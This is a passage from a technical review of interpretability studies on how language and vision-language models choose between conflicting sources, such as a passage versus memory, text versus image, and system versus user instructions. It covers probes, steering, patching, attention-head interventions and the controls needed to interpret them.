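Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied conflicting instructions instead of conflicting facts. In one prompt, the developer's system message asks for at least 10 sentences, while the user asks for fewer than five. In other prompts, the user's message contains both instructions, attributed to people of different status, such as a CEO and an intern. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted which instruction, if either, the model would obey. Their AUROC was about 0.89 or higher at every layer and leveled off around layer 10, so Zeng concluded that the model encodes its decision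 early.

The starting point is probably high because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUROC, although some were much more common than others. If the outcomes made up 80%, 15% and 5% of samples, a probe that ignored the hidden state and always predicted those frequencies would score 0.875. The rise above the starting level is therefore more informative than the level itself.

Zeng also compared the directions of the layer-12 probes for obeying the higher-ranking instruction. The system-versus-user direction had cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.03 with the directions for the three kinds of social status, which had similarities of 0.10 to 0.13 with one another. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have similarities within about 0.03 of zero, so the social directions overlap slightly with one another but almost not at all with the system-versus-user direction.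 However, noise in the fitting also makes directions diverge. Training two probes on separate halves of the same data would show how similar their directions can be when they track the same thing.

### What a rising curve can mean

If a probe for source preference becomes more accurate between layers 10 and 20, the model may be choosing its source in those layers. It may instead have chosen earlier, in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Or the probe may be detecting the model's answer rather than its choice of source.

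The sky question shows how the last two can happen. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is +1 if the model is going to answer "gray" and −1 if it is going to answer "blue". A second entry is +1 if the passage says gray and −1 if it says blue. The product of the two entries gives the source exactly, since it is +1 when the model follows the passage and −1 when it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two entries can predict the source better than chance. If a later layer writes the product into a third entry, the probe's accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%, even though the model settled on its answer earlier.

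Suppose the passage gives the color as gray in 80% of the items, and the model follows the passage half the time, whichever color it gives. When the model answers "gray", it is following the passage 80% of the time, and when it answers "blue", it is following the photograph 80% of the time. A probe that reads only the upcoming answer would therefore be right about the source 80% of the time. Its accuracy would rise at the layers where the answer becomes readable.

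To check for this, researchers can balance the answers between the sources and train two probes at every layer on the same items, one to predict the source and one to predict the answer. If the source becomes predictable several layers before the answer, the source probe must be using something other than the answer. If the accuracy of both probes rises together, the model may never represent the choice of source separately. A nonlinear probe can help with the other ambiguity. If it succeeds at layer 10 where the linear probe fails, the information was already present at that layer and only its form changed later.

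The logit lens, the layer-by-layer unembedding that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used near the balance point, is a simpler way to follow the answer. It shows LLaVA-v1.6 committing to an answer midway through the network and Qwen2.5-VL switching sharply in its late layers, according to *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models examples that pointed to different rules and found that confidence in either rule appeared suddenly in the late layers. A late switch doesn't prove that the answer formed late, because the logit lens can miss an answer that an earlier layer holds in a different form.

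Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, compared the logit lens with probes for what an image shows. They gave ten models images that conflict with the model's memory, such as a blue banana. A tenth of the way through the network, probes could already identify the color in the image with an AUROC above 0.86, about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". With the logit lens, the image's answer overtook the remembered one much later, on average 36 to 71% of the way through, depending on the model.

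So a probe can often decode a source's answer well before the logit lens shows that answer winning. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to predict the winner from how strongly the altered color changed the hidden state, but the AUROC was only 0.528. They did not train a probe to predict the winner, so these layers may still contain information about the choice.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, came closest to the full comparison. They gave a medical vision-language model, Hulu-Med 4B, radiology images with text asserting a wrong answer. One probe detected the conflict, and another predicted whether the model would follow the text. They also tracked the answer margin with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. The conflict probe leveled off around layers 17 to 21, with an AUROC above 0.97. The probe that predicted whether the model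 would follow the text peaked three to five layers later, with an F1 of about 0.85 to 0.87. The margin shifted from favoring the correct answer to favoring the text's answer between layers 18 and 25.

The probe for following the text works best in roughly the same layers where the answer changes, so it may be detecting either the answer or the choice of source. When Zhu and colleagues suppressed a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, the conflict probe remained accurate while the probe for following the text got much worse. This supports the distinction between detecting a conflict and resolving it. It doesn't show whether the second probe detects the source or the answer, because the suppression also changed the model's answers. The text was also always wrong, so "follows the text" and "answers incorrectly" were the same label, which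 a probe that recognized difficult images could have predicted.

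## Testing a direction by intervening on the model

A probe can predict a model's choice from information that the model never uses to make it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Llama-3.1-8B received conflicting system and user messages and followed the system message in 10% of trials. A linear probe on its hidden states predicted the outcome with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a baseline that used only metadata about each trial. The 17-point gap shows that the hidden states contain information about the outcome beyond what the baseline captured, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it.

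### Three ways to intervene

Let d be a direction of length 1, so that d · h gives the position of hidden state h along it. The three interventions replace h with h′:

steering: h′ = h + αd

patching along d: h′ = h + (d · h_other − d · h) d

ablation: h′ = h − (d · h) d

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden state for every input, with a strength α that the researcher chooses. Patching replaces the hidden state's position along d with the position from a run on another input and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Ablation sets the position to zero, but real inputs may never produce zero, so researchers sometimes use the average position instead.

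Steering and patching test whether a change along d is enough to change the answer, while ablation tests whether the model needs d. If d carries the preference, ablating it should make text-following and image-following items harder to tell apart. A null result from ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use d. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work showing that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another component.

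A positive result from steering can also mislead, because any large enough vector disrupts a model. Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length helps, as does counting answers that match neither source. Steering in both directions is another good check, because a vector that merely damages the model is unlikely to increase answers from memory with one sign and answers from the passage with the other.

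### Steering between a passage and memory

Lou and colleagues ran this two-way test on four models. They added a multiple of their direction to the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer, choosing the strength on validation data. They then searched the first 256 generated tokens for the two candidate answers, keeping separate classes for responses that contained both or neither. These are the percentages of answers from memory only and from the passage only on NQ-Swap, a dataset built by name-swapping:

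| Model | Memory, unsteered | Memory, random splits | Memory, steered | Passage, unsteered | Passage, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 32.2 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 33.5 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

Steering worked in both directions in every model, though the size of the effect varied widely. It also worked when the evidence for the passage's answer was stronger. At the highest of four evidence levels, Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory 17.1% of the time without steering and 47.9% with it.

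Individual answers often passed through a mixed stage as the strength increased. In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which country joined Mexico and the United States in NAFTA, and was given a passage that supported Brooklyn. It answered Canada at first. At an intermediate strength it answered Brooklyn and then corrected itself, and at a higher strength it answered only Brooklyn. Other answers did not change at any tested strength. For example, when a passage placed the George V Coast in Africa, the model never answered Antarctica.

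The random-split control is weaker than it looks. The control uses directions from random splits of the data, with the same coefficient as the real direction. But two random halves of a dataset have nearly the same average, so the difference between their averages is a very short vector. Lou and colleagues' formula does not rescale this vector. If they didn't rescale it in practice, the control barely changed the hidden states, and we would expect it to have little effect whatever the real direction encodes.

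The position of the intervention within a layer also matters. Lou and colleagues normally steer after the feedforward part. When they instead fitted and applied the direction between the attention and feedforward parts, Gemma-2-9B's memory rate was 33.8%, almost the same as without steering. For Qwen3-8B, the earlier position worked better, giving a memory rate of 62.4% instead of 54.6%.

### Transfer and its costs

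A direction that encodes a general preference should work on datasets that played no part in fitting it. Lou and colleagues tested the NQ-Swap direction on four others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Dataset | Memory, unsteered | Memory, steered | Passage or prompt, unsteered | Passage or prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 34.1% |
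| MemoTrap | 66.7% | 75.4% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% | 38.9% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

ParaConflict uses coherent passages that support a false fact, while MemoTrap asks the model to end a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar word. The direction transferred strongly to ParaConflict but hardly at all to CounterFact. The weak CounterFact result may be specific to Llama, because steering raised Gemma-2-9B's memory rate on that dataset from 48.0% to 76.8%.

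Some of these gains may come from a drop in valid outputs. In a separate test of steering strength on CounterFact, the number of valid outputs fell from 2,160 without steering to 1,565 at the selected strength, while the memory rate rose from 36.1% to 48.1%. If these rates are shares of the valid outputs, the number of memory answers fell from about 780 to 753. On ParaConflict, almost all outputs stayed valid, so lost outputs don't explain the large shift toward memory there. Lou and colleagues say that they selected the strengths on NQ-Swap alone, but the selected strengths reported for this test vary by dataset, from 1.6 to 3.0 for steering toward memory.

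These strengths are large. If the direction is the unscaled difference between two averages, a strength of 1 moves the average hidden state for prompts with a passage to the average for prompts without one. A strength of 3 moves it three times as far, to hidden states that ordinary prompts may never produce.

Steering also reduced accuracy when there was no conflicting passage. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had always answered correctly without steering, pushing it toward memory lowered accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset, and pushing it toward the passage lowered accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%. The losses from pushing toward memory are hard to explain if the direction encodes only a preference, because the model was already answering correctly from memory. Some of the effect must come from general disruption or from something else the direction encodes.

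Lou and colleagues also applied the direction to tasks where the model has to use documents, earlier conversations or explicit rules. Llama-3.1-8B improved most on RGB, from 62% to 82%. In this task, retrieved passages support false answers, and the model gets credit for repeating them. They interpret the gain as better use of external information. But the examples they list come from positive strengths, which by their definition push the model toward memory. In one, a strength of 1.5 changed the model's answer for the winner of the 2013 Wimbledon men's singles from Andy Murray to the false answer, Dominic Thiem. Either the sign changed between experiments, or the direction does something different on these tasks. Either way, the gains don't confirm that the direction encodes a preference between memory and context.

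### What the matched controls leave for preference

The most informative controls steer the model with directions fitted on supporting or irrelevant passages. These directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 with the conflict direction, but they cannot reflect a choice between conflicting answers because neither was fitted on examples with a conflict. If they still steer the model, they probably do so through something simpler, such as the presence of a passage.

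On ParaConflict, the conflict direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's memory rate from 15.9% to 86.5%. The supporting-passage direction raised it to 72.6% and the irrelevant-passage direction to 74.0%. The irrelevant-passage direction therefore reproduced (74.0 − 15.9)/(86.5 − 15.9), or 82%, of the effect. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | Toward memory: supporting passage | Toward memory: irrelevant passage | Toward context: supporting passage | Toward context: irrelevant passage |
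|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 80% | 82% | 18% | 10% |
| MacNoise | 77% | 58% | 22% | 39% |
| MemoTrap | 27% | 48% | 74% | 65% |
| CounterFact | 55% | 71% | opposite effect | opposite effect |

The irrelevant-passage direction accounts for an average of 65% of the effect of steering toward memory. So most of the apparent preference for memory can come from making a prompt with a passage look more like a prompt without one. That would make the model rely less on the passage even if the hidden states did not represent the choice between sources.

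The controls explain less of the shift toward context, except on MemoTrap. On CounterFact, the conflict direction raised the context rate by 3.3 points, while both controls lowered it. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the conflict direction encodes more than the presence of a passage. Lou and colleagues fitted the direction on prompts where the model gave the passage's answer, so the additional information could be that a conflict exists, or that the model is about to copy a word from the passage, rather than a preference.

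These shares are approximate, since a longer control vector would have a larger effect. A more direct test would remove the component along the irrelevant-passage direction and steer with what is left. With a cosine of 0.88, the remaining vector would be about 48% as long as the original. Researchers could also contrast a supporting passage with a conflicting one, so that both sides contain a passage. Lou and colleagues define that contrast in an appendix but do not include it in their comparison of controls.

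### Learning a direction from its effects

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, had already developed a method that keeps the passage in every prompt. The two prompts in each pair share a question and a passage, such as one that gives London as the capital of France, and differ only in the stated intent. The first prompt tells the model to ignore the context, and the second tells it to use only the context. A pair counts as correct if the model answers Paris to the first and London to the second.

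They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow these instructions, then used patching to find where the model processed them. Replacing the attention outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 with those from the other prompt was enough to switch the answer's source. When they patched between prompts with the same intent but different answers, the results pointed to later layers, with layer 24 important for both remembered and context-supported answers. The model therefore seems to represent which source to use before it retrieves the answer, an order that can't be established with a probe whose accuracy rises along with the answer.

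Minder and colleagues found a single direction at layer 16 by patching one coordinate between the two prompts in a pair. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the direction until the patched run gave the other prompt's answer. They then removed the instruction and set the coordinate by hand, to 6 for answers from context and −6 for answers from memory. The model answered 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 95% with the instruction. The wording of the instruction cannot explain this result, because the steered prompts contained no instruction.

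Fine-tuning might have created the direction, so Minder and colleagues also tried it on models without that training. In the original instruct model, steering along the direction gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far above what the model achieved with written instructions. In the base model, which has no instruction training, steering gave 0% without examples. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the steered base model did better than the steered fine-tuned one. The direction therefore predates the fine-tuning, but steering along it only works when the model can already do the task. They also found directions with similar effects in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

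In runs without steering, versions of the model whose hidden states for the two intents were farther apart along the direction also followed the instructions better, with a correlation of 0.908. This suggests that the models normally use the direction. However, they followed the context better when it stated the answer than when they had to use it in a calculation, so part of the direction may encode copying.

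Lou and colleagues used this method as a baseline. On NQ-Swap, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's memory rate by 19.8 points, while their own direction raised it by 23.1. In the other three models, the baseline's gain was a little over half of theirs. Both prompts in each of Minder and colleagues' pairs contain a passage, so the presence of a passage cannot explain the baseline's effects. These effects are better evidence that the models represent which source to use, although following an instruction about sources may differ from the preference a model shows without one.

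### Steering between text and images

Zhang and colleagues also contrast two instructions, but they average the differences instead of training a direction on its effects. They add the result to every token at one layer, at every step of generation. They tested two models that often followed the image by steering them toward text, and two others by steering them toward the image. On MC2, the percentages of answers that followed the target source were:

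| Model | Target | Unsteered | Instruction | Best other prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4 | 37.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering raised text choices by 28.2 points, while the instruction raised them by 2.3. Although the steering direction was estimated from instructions, it probably had a larger effect than an instruction because the added vector is so large. Zhang and colleagues scale it to the length of an average hidden state and report that even larger vectors make the model repeat itself or write nonsense. The comparison with an instruction alone also exaggerates the advantage of steering, because four worked examples in the prompt raised text choices to 61.1%.

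The steered models also did better on tasks with misleading text. On one part of the PhD hallucination benchmark, steering toward the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4%. In an example with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering toward text at layer 22 increased the generated token's attention to the text two layers later. This suggests that the vector affects how the model gathers information from its sources, not only which answer scores highest at the last layer.

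### Choosing between two documents

Using documents for both sources removes the contrast between having a passage and not having one. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model two documents that supported different answers. They took the average hidden state when the model answered from Document 2 and subtracted the average when it answered from Document 1. At layer 13, the projection onto this direction predicted the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994 on new items.

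These hidden states come from when the model was writing its answer, and readings from the end of the prompt were much weaker. The high AUROC could therefore reflect an answer the model had already settled on. Steering is more useful evidence here because it was applied to the last prompt tokens as well as the start of the answer.

They steered the model on 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders. Without steering, it answered from Document 2 in 51.5% of cases. Steering toward Document 2 raised this to 74.7% of the cases with a clear answer; 41 answers switched in the intended direction and one switched the other way. Steering toward Document 1 lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction at the same strengths left the rate between 51.0% and 52.3%. This is a better control than Lou and colleagues' random splits because the random vector was as long as the real one. The strongest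 vectors would be only about a tenth as long as a hidden state with 1,000 entries, whereas Zhang and colleagues add a vector about as long as the hidden state.

The result was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B. The real direction changed the source of the answer in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the direction gave little control over the model.

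Changing the source also doesn't make a model mention that the documents disagree. Assefa and Cho found a separate direction for disclosure, at layer 17. They tested it on 109 cases where the model had been told to describe any conflict but had given only one answer. Steering along this direction made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, meant to stop the model from defaulting to one side, raised this to 46.

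### A few attention heads instead of one direction

*Beyond Modality Preference* looks for the attention heads through which the image and the text compete. Its method starts with three runs of each item, one with both sources, one with only the image and one with only the text. It then repeats the conflict run while replacing one head's output at the last prompt token with that head's output from a single-source run. With m as the answer margin, positive for text, the effects are

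C_image = m − m(head output from the image-only run)

C_text = m(head output from the text-only run) − m

and the head's score is the average over samples of

min[max(0, C_image), max(0, C_text)]

Suppose the margin is 0.5. Patching in the head's image-only output lowers it to 0.1, and patching in its text-only output raises it to 0.6. The effects are 0.4 and 0.1, and the head's score on this sample is the smaller one, 0.1. A head therefore scores well only if it can move the margin in both directions.

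Ten samples were enough to select 30 heads from more than 1,000. To control the model, the method raises these heads' attention scores by up to 30 for tokens from the chosen source and lowers them by the same amount for tokens from the other source. The table compares the percentage of answers on MC2 that followed the target source under this method and under Zhang and colleagues' steering.

| Model | Image: unsteered | Image: direction | Image: heads | Text: unsteered | Text: direction | Text: heads |
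|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 | 60.0 | 79.5 | 42.2 | 61.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 | 51.8 | 59.8 | 55.3 | 79.5 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 | 43.7 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 56.8 | 74.0 | 86.0 |

The heads gave better control in every case. Steering InternVL3-8B toward the image with the direction reduced text answers from 56.8% to 15.0% but did not increase image answers. The model mostly gave answers that matched neither source, which is why researchers should report both text and image answers. Unsteered Qwen2.5-VL-7B favored text in these tests but favored the image in Zhang and colleagues' results on the same benchmark. The prompts or scoring probably differed, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

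The choice of heads mattered. Changing 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B had little effect, with 47.5% image answers in one test and 44.6% text answers in the other. Changing random heads from the same layers as the selected ones had somewhat more effect, at 54.8% and 50.6%. Changing all the heads gave 77.1% and 86.7%, about the same as changing only the selected 30.

However, the intervention is closer to hiding a source than to changing a preference. Attention weights depend exponentially on attention scores, so at the default strength, the ratio between the two sources' weights changes by a factor of e^60 in the highest-scoring head. In a head with a tenth of the top score, the ratio still changes about 400-fold. The selected heads therefore put almost no weight on the other source. As this would suggest, Qwen3-VL-8B gave 86.8% text answers, close to the 87.9% it gave when it received only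 the text.

The patching score has a related limitation, because a head in an image-only run may carry the image's answer, such as "blue", rather than an instruction to follow the image. Patching in its output would favor "blue" either way. Minder and colleagues avoid this by patching between prompts that contain the same two answers and differ only in intent. The 30 heads are a major route for information from the sources to the answer, but the experiments don't show that these heads decide which source the model follows.

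Hiding a source also discards useful information when the sources agree. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.5% of questions correctly with both the image and matching text, and 85.4% with the image alone. A variant of the method therefore weakens the intervention when the image-only and text-only predictions are similar.

### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Patching along a direction can change an answer even if the model normally ignores that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as

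y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two values. Patching along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run, even though the patch did not change the third value, which is the one the network normally uses. The patch worked because the difference in the first value between the two runs made the second value nonzero.

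Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to supply the last name in sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then have John give something to someone. The right answer is Mary, because John has already been named twice. They trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names. Inside one feedforward layer, patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's margin for the right name, although patching the whole layer had no such effect. Most of the direction lay in dimensions that do not affect the layer's output. When they patched along only the part that does, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

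The results were very different for a direction in the hidden state after the same layer. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the margin, so the model favored the wrong name on average. Patching only its readable part still removed 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching in the hidden state is less prone to this problem than patching inside a feedforward layer. This is reassuring for research on preference directions, which are normally fitted and tested in the hidden state.

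Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that information spread across several dimensions will usually have some part that later weights ignore, so finding such a part doesn't show that a direction is false. They apply the test to the third value in the tiny network, which does carry the signal. Keeping only its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

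That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the readable part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling that part to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it gives an output of 5, the same as the full direction. The misleading direction also gives 5, since a network with one output can read only one line. The tiny network is therefore useless for judging the test, whichever version one uses. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's distinction between used and unused directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden values can reverse their roles.

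Wu and colleagues make a more persuasive criticism of the GPT-2 experiment in their reply. Patching in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they treat as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the margin without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, noting that several components often contribute to an answer. They argue that a component can matter if patching it consistently removes half the margin, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. Both groups are right about what their measure captures, so a steering study should report the change in margin as well as how often the answer changes.

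Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. With only one pair to fit, training could find a direction that simply produces one particular answer. They call for many training examples and tests on new ones. The preference studies generally meet this standard. Wu and colleagues agree with the other group that the hidden state after GPT-2's ninth layer contains the information about name order.

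How strongly the objection applies depends on how the direction was found. Minder and colleagues trained their direction to change answers, so it could in principle activate a dormant pathway. The direction also correlates with performance in ordinary runs, which makes this less likely. A difference in means has almost no component along a dimension that never varies in the data, so it largely avoids this particular mechanism. But adding a very large multiple of it can still push the hidden state outside its normal range and trigger computations that ordinary inputs do not.

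Assefa and Cho checked whether the Qwen model writes to the direction during normal operation. They selected about 156 feedforward neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, whose activity predicted which document the model would choose, and measured how far the neurons' outputs moved the hidden state along the direction. These outputs alone distinguished the two choices with an AUROC of 0.934. In Gemma 3 1B, the figure was 0.974, compared with an average of 0.546 for random neurons from the same layers. Both models therefore write to the direction, although the weak steering in Gemma suggests that its later layers make little use of it.

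## Surface features that a direction can pick up instead

A direction can predict which source a model follows, and steering along it can even change the model's choice, even if the direction represents some other difference between the two groups of samples. A hidden state with only two entries can show how this happens.

### The option-letter example

Let the hidden state be

h = (s, 2p)

where s is +1 if the model follows the text and −1 if it follows the image, and p is +1 if the model is about to choose option A and −1 if it is about to choose option B. Suppose the text's answer is option A in 90% of the training items, and the model follows each source half the time, whatever the letters. When it follows the text, p is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so the average hidden state is (1, 1.6). When it follows the image, the average is (−1, −1.6). The difference in means is therefore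 (2, 3.2).

A hidden state's score along this direction is 2s + 6.4p, which always has the same sign as p. The direction therefore tracks the letter, and it classifies 90% of such items correctly. A random held-out set would not reveal the problem, because it would have the same imbalance. But on a test set where the text's answer is always B, p = −s, so the score is −4.4s and every prediction is wrong. If the letters are balanced in training, p averages zero in both groups. The difference in means is then (2, 0), which classifies both kinds of item correctly.

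Logistic regression would avoid this problem in the example, because the first entry separates the groups perfectly. It no longer does when the source signal is noisy. If the first entry has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear classifier uses both entries. It is right on 93% of items like those in training, but on only 46% of items where the text's answer is always B. A classifier that used only the first entry would be right on 84% of items of each kind.

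### The same words as text and as a picture

The order of the sources is as easy to reverse as the option letters, and for many models the order matters more than the kind of source. Lee, Yoon and Kim tested 13 models, three of them proprietary, on passages supplied either as plain text or as a picture of it. The words are the same in both versions, so the content can't explain why a model follows one more often than the other. Poor reading doesn't seem to explain it either, since the three models they checked transcribed the pictures almost perfectly.

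They first tested one passage at a time. They asked each question five times without a passage, kept it only if the model always gave the same answer, and then supplied a passage that contradicted that answer. A model counted as following the passage only if all three of its responses did. On ConflictQA, whose passages come from language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 53% of the passages as pictures and 21% as text. LLaVA-v1.6-7B showed the opposite pattern on NQ-Swap, following about 28% as pictures and 57% as text. The form mattered less for most of the other models. For nine of the ten open models, the picture and text rates on ConflictQA differed by at most 9 points.

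The two-document test put a text and a picture in the same prompt, each supporting a different wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly from memory. Swapping which passage appears as text and which as a picture cancels any advantage one passage has over the other. The researchers then reversed the order of the documents.

The table shows how often answers on ConflictQA followed the picture, as a share of the answers that followed either document. The last two columns split the log odds of a text answer into a source effect, positive for text, and an order effect, positive for whichever document comes last. The calculation uses the same half-sum and half-difference that separate a source effect from an option-position effect, and it assumes that the two effects are additive.

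| Model | Picture's share, picture first | Picture's share, picture last | Source effect | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 92.3% | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 81.7% | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.9% | 89.6% | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.5% | 86.9% | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 9.2% | 7.2% | 2.4 | −0.1 |

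Reversing the order moved the picture's share across 50%, flipping the sign of the preference, in 8 of the 13 models. On NQ-Swap, the paper reports 6 flips. One of these is OmniVinci, whose share went only from 50.5% to 49.6%. The count leaves out Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although its preference also flips in the paper's unnormalized rates. The order also affected individual answers. InternVL3-8B switched documents in 67% of the ConflictQA pairs, compared with 4% for Claude and none for LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

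Seven of the eight models that flipped on ConflictQA favored whichever document came last, but this may not be a general pattern. When both documents were texts or both were pictures, the normalized gap was never more than about 20 points, while pairing a text with a picture produced gaps of up to 95. If the smaller gaps compare the first document with the second, order matters mainly when a text is paired with a picture.

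The gaps also depended heavily on the dataset and were generally wider on ConflictQA than on NQ-Swap. Lee, Yoon and Kim suggest that form matters more when the passages have less in common. In NQ-Swap, 97.9% of the pairs of original and altered passages are identical once the answers are masked. In ConflictQA, no pairs are identical, and the two passages differ in length by 37% on average. But these figures compare a passage that supports the model's memory with one that contradicts it, while the two-document test used two contradicting passages, so the explanation is still a guess.

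Several other changes to the setup moved the preference:

- Asking GPT-5.4 to consider the text and the picture jointly raised the picture's share from 51% to 86% when the picture came first. The same request made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more balanced.
- Coloring the whole picture had little effect, but highlighting only the words that gave the answer had a large one.
- Cutting and resizing the pictures in LLaVA's way turned Qwen2.5-VL's slight lean toward pictures into a lean toward text about as strong as LLaVA's own, with no change to Qwen's weights. The resizing may also have made the words harder to read, in which case it weakened the evidence and not the preference.

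The form of a passage also affected answers when nothing contradicted it. The researchers put one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the useful passage was a picture, especially in the middle of the list. But the irrelevant passages were all text, so the picture may have helped only because it stood out.

### Steering in one order at a time

Lee, Yoon and Kim also tried to steer Qwen2.5-VL-7B toward text, using a separate direction for each order. At the highest strength, the picture's share fell from 89% to 80% when the text came first. It fell from 31% to 7% when the picture came first, so steering strengthened the preference for text that the model already had in that order. Preference training, which rewarded the factual answer over the one in a misleading picture, had a similar effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on conflicts did better, lowering the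 picture's share from 87% to 76% in the text-first order while barely changing it in the picture-first order.

Lee, Yoon and Kim count the steering result as a failure because they wanted balance. The result is more favorable as a test of the directions, since both directions pushed answers toward text. They multiplied the odds of a text answer by about 2 in one order and 6 in the other.

Either direction may still encode something other than the text. If the text always comes first, for example, labeling samples by whether the model follows the text gives the same labels as labeling them by whether it follows the first document, so the direction may encode position instead.

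Exchanging the two directions would separate them. A text-first direction that encodes the text should still push toward text when the picture comes first, while one that encodes the first document should push toward the picture. Lee, Yoon and Kim applied each direction only to its own order. If d_source is the part that stands for the text and d_first the part that stands for the first document, the directions are roughly

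d(text first) = d_source + d_first

d(picture first) = d_source − d_first

and half their sum leaves d_source.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* gives some support to this kind of averaging, although its conflicts are between instructions. A difference in means separated the outcomes best across four kinds of conflict, but steering with it raised the success rate only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with a single logistic regression for all four conflicts did no better. Its success rate appeared to reach 0.276 at one setting, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised the genuine success rate to 0.530. Averaging probably helps because it partly cancels features specific to one conflict, such as a word in its instructions.

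### Is the preference an artifact?

Lee, Yoon and Kim call modality preference "an artifact of the evaluation setup" rather than a lasting trait of the model. This seems to conflict with the results of Barua and colleagues, whose fitted weights for text and images hardly changed when they damaged the inputs in new ways. The disagreement comes partly from what each group varied. The weights were stable across kinds of damage within one model and dataset, but that doesn't show whether they would stay stable if the order changed.

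Barua and colleagues' model allows an indirect check for order effects. If order pushed every answer toward the last source by a constant amount, their rule would need a constant term. Adding one, along with a free weight on the prior, raised R² by at most 0.017, so a large constant push is unlikely in their prompts. If order instead reduced the influence of the earlier source's evidence, the effect would be harder to notice because the weights would already include it. Some of Qwen3.5's apparent preference for images could come from such an effect.

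Neither study suggests a strong source preference in the smaller Qwen2.5-VL models. Barua and colleagues' weights for the 3B version favor text only modestly, and the 7B version's source effect in the table above is close to zero. Document order accounts for nearly all of the strong preference that the 7B version appears to show, whichever document comes first.

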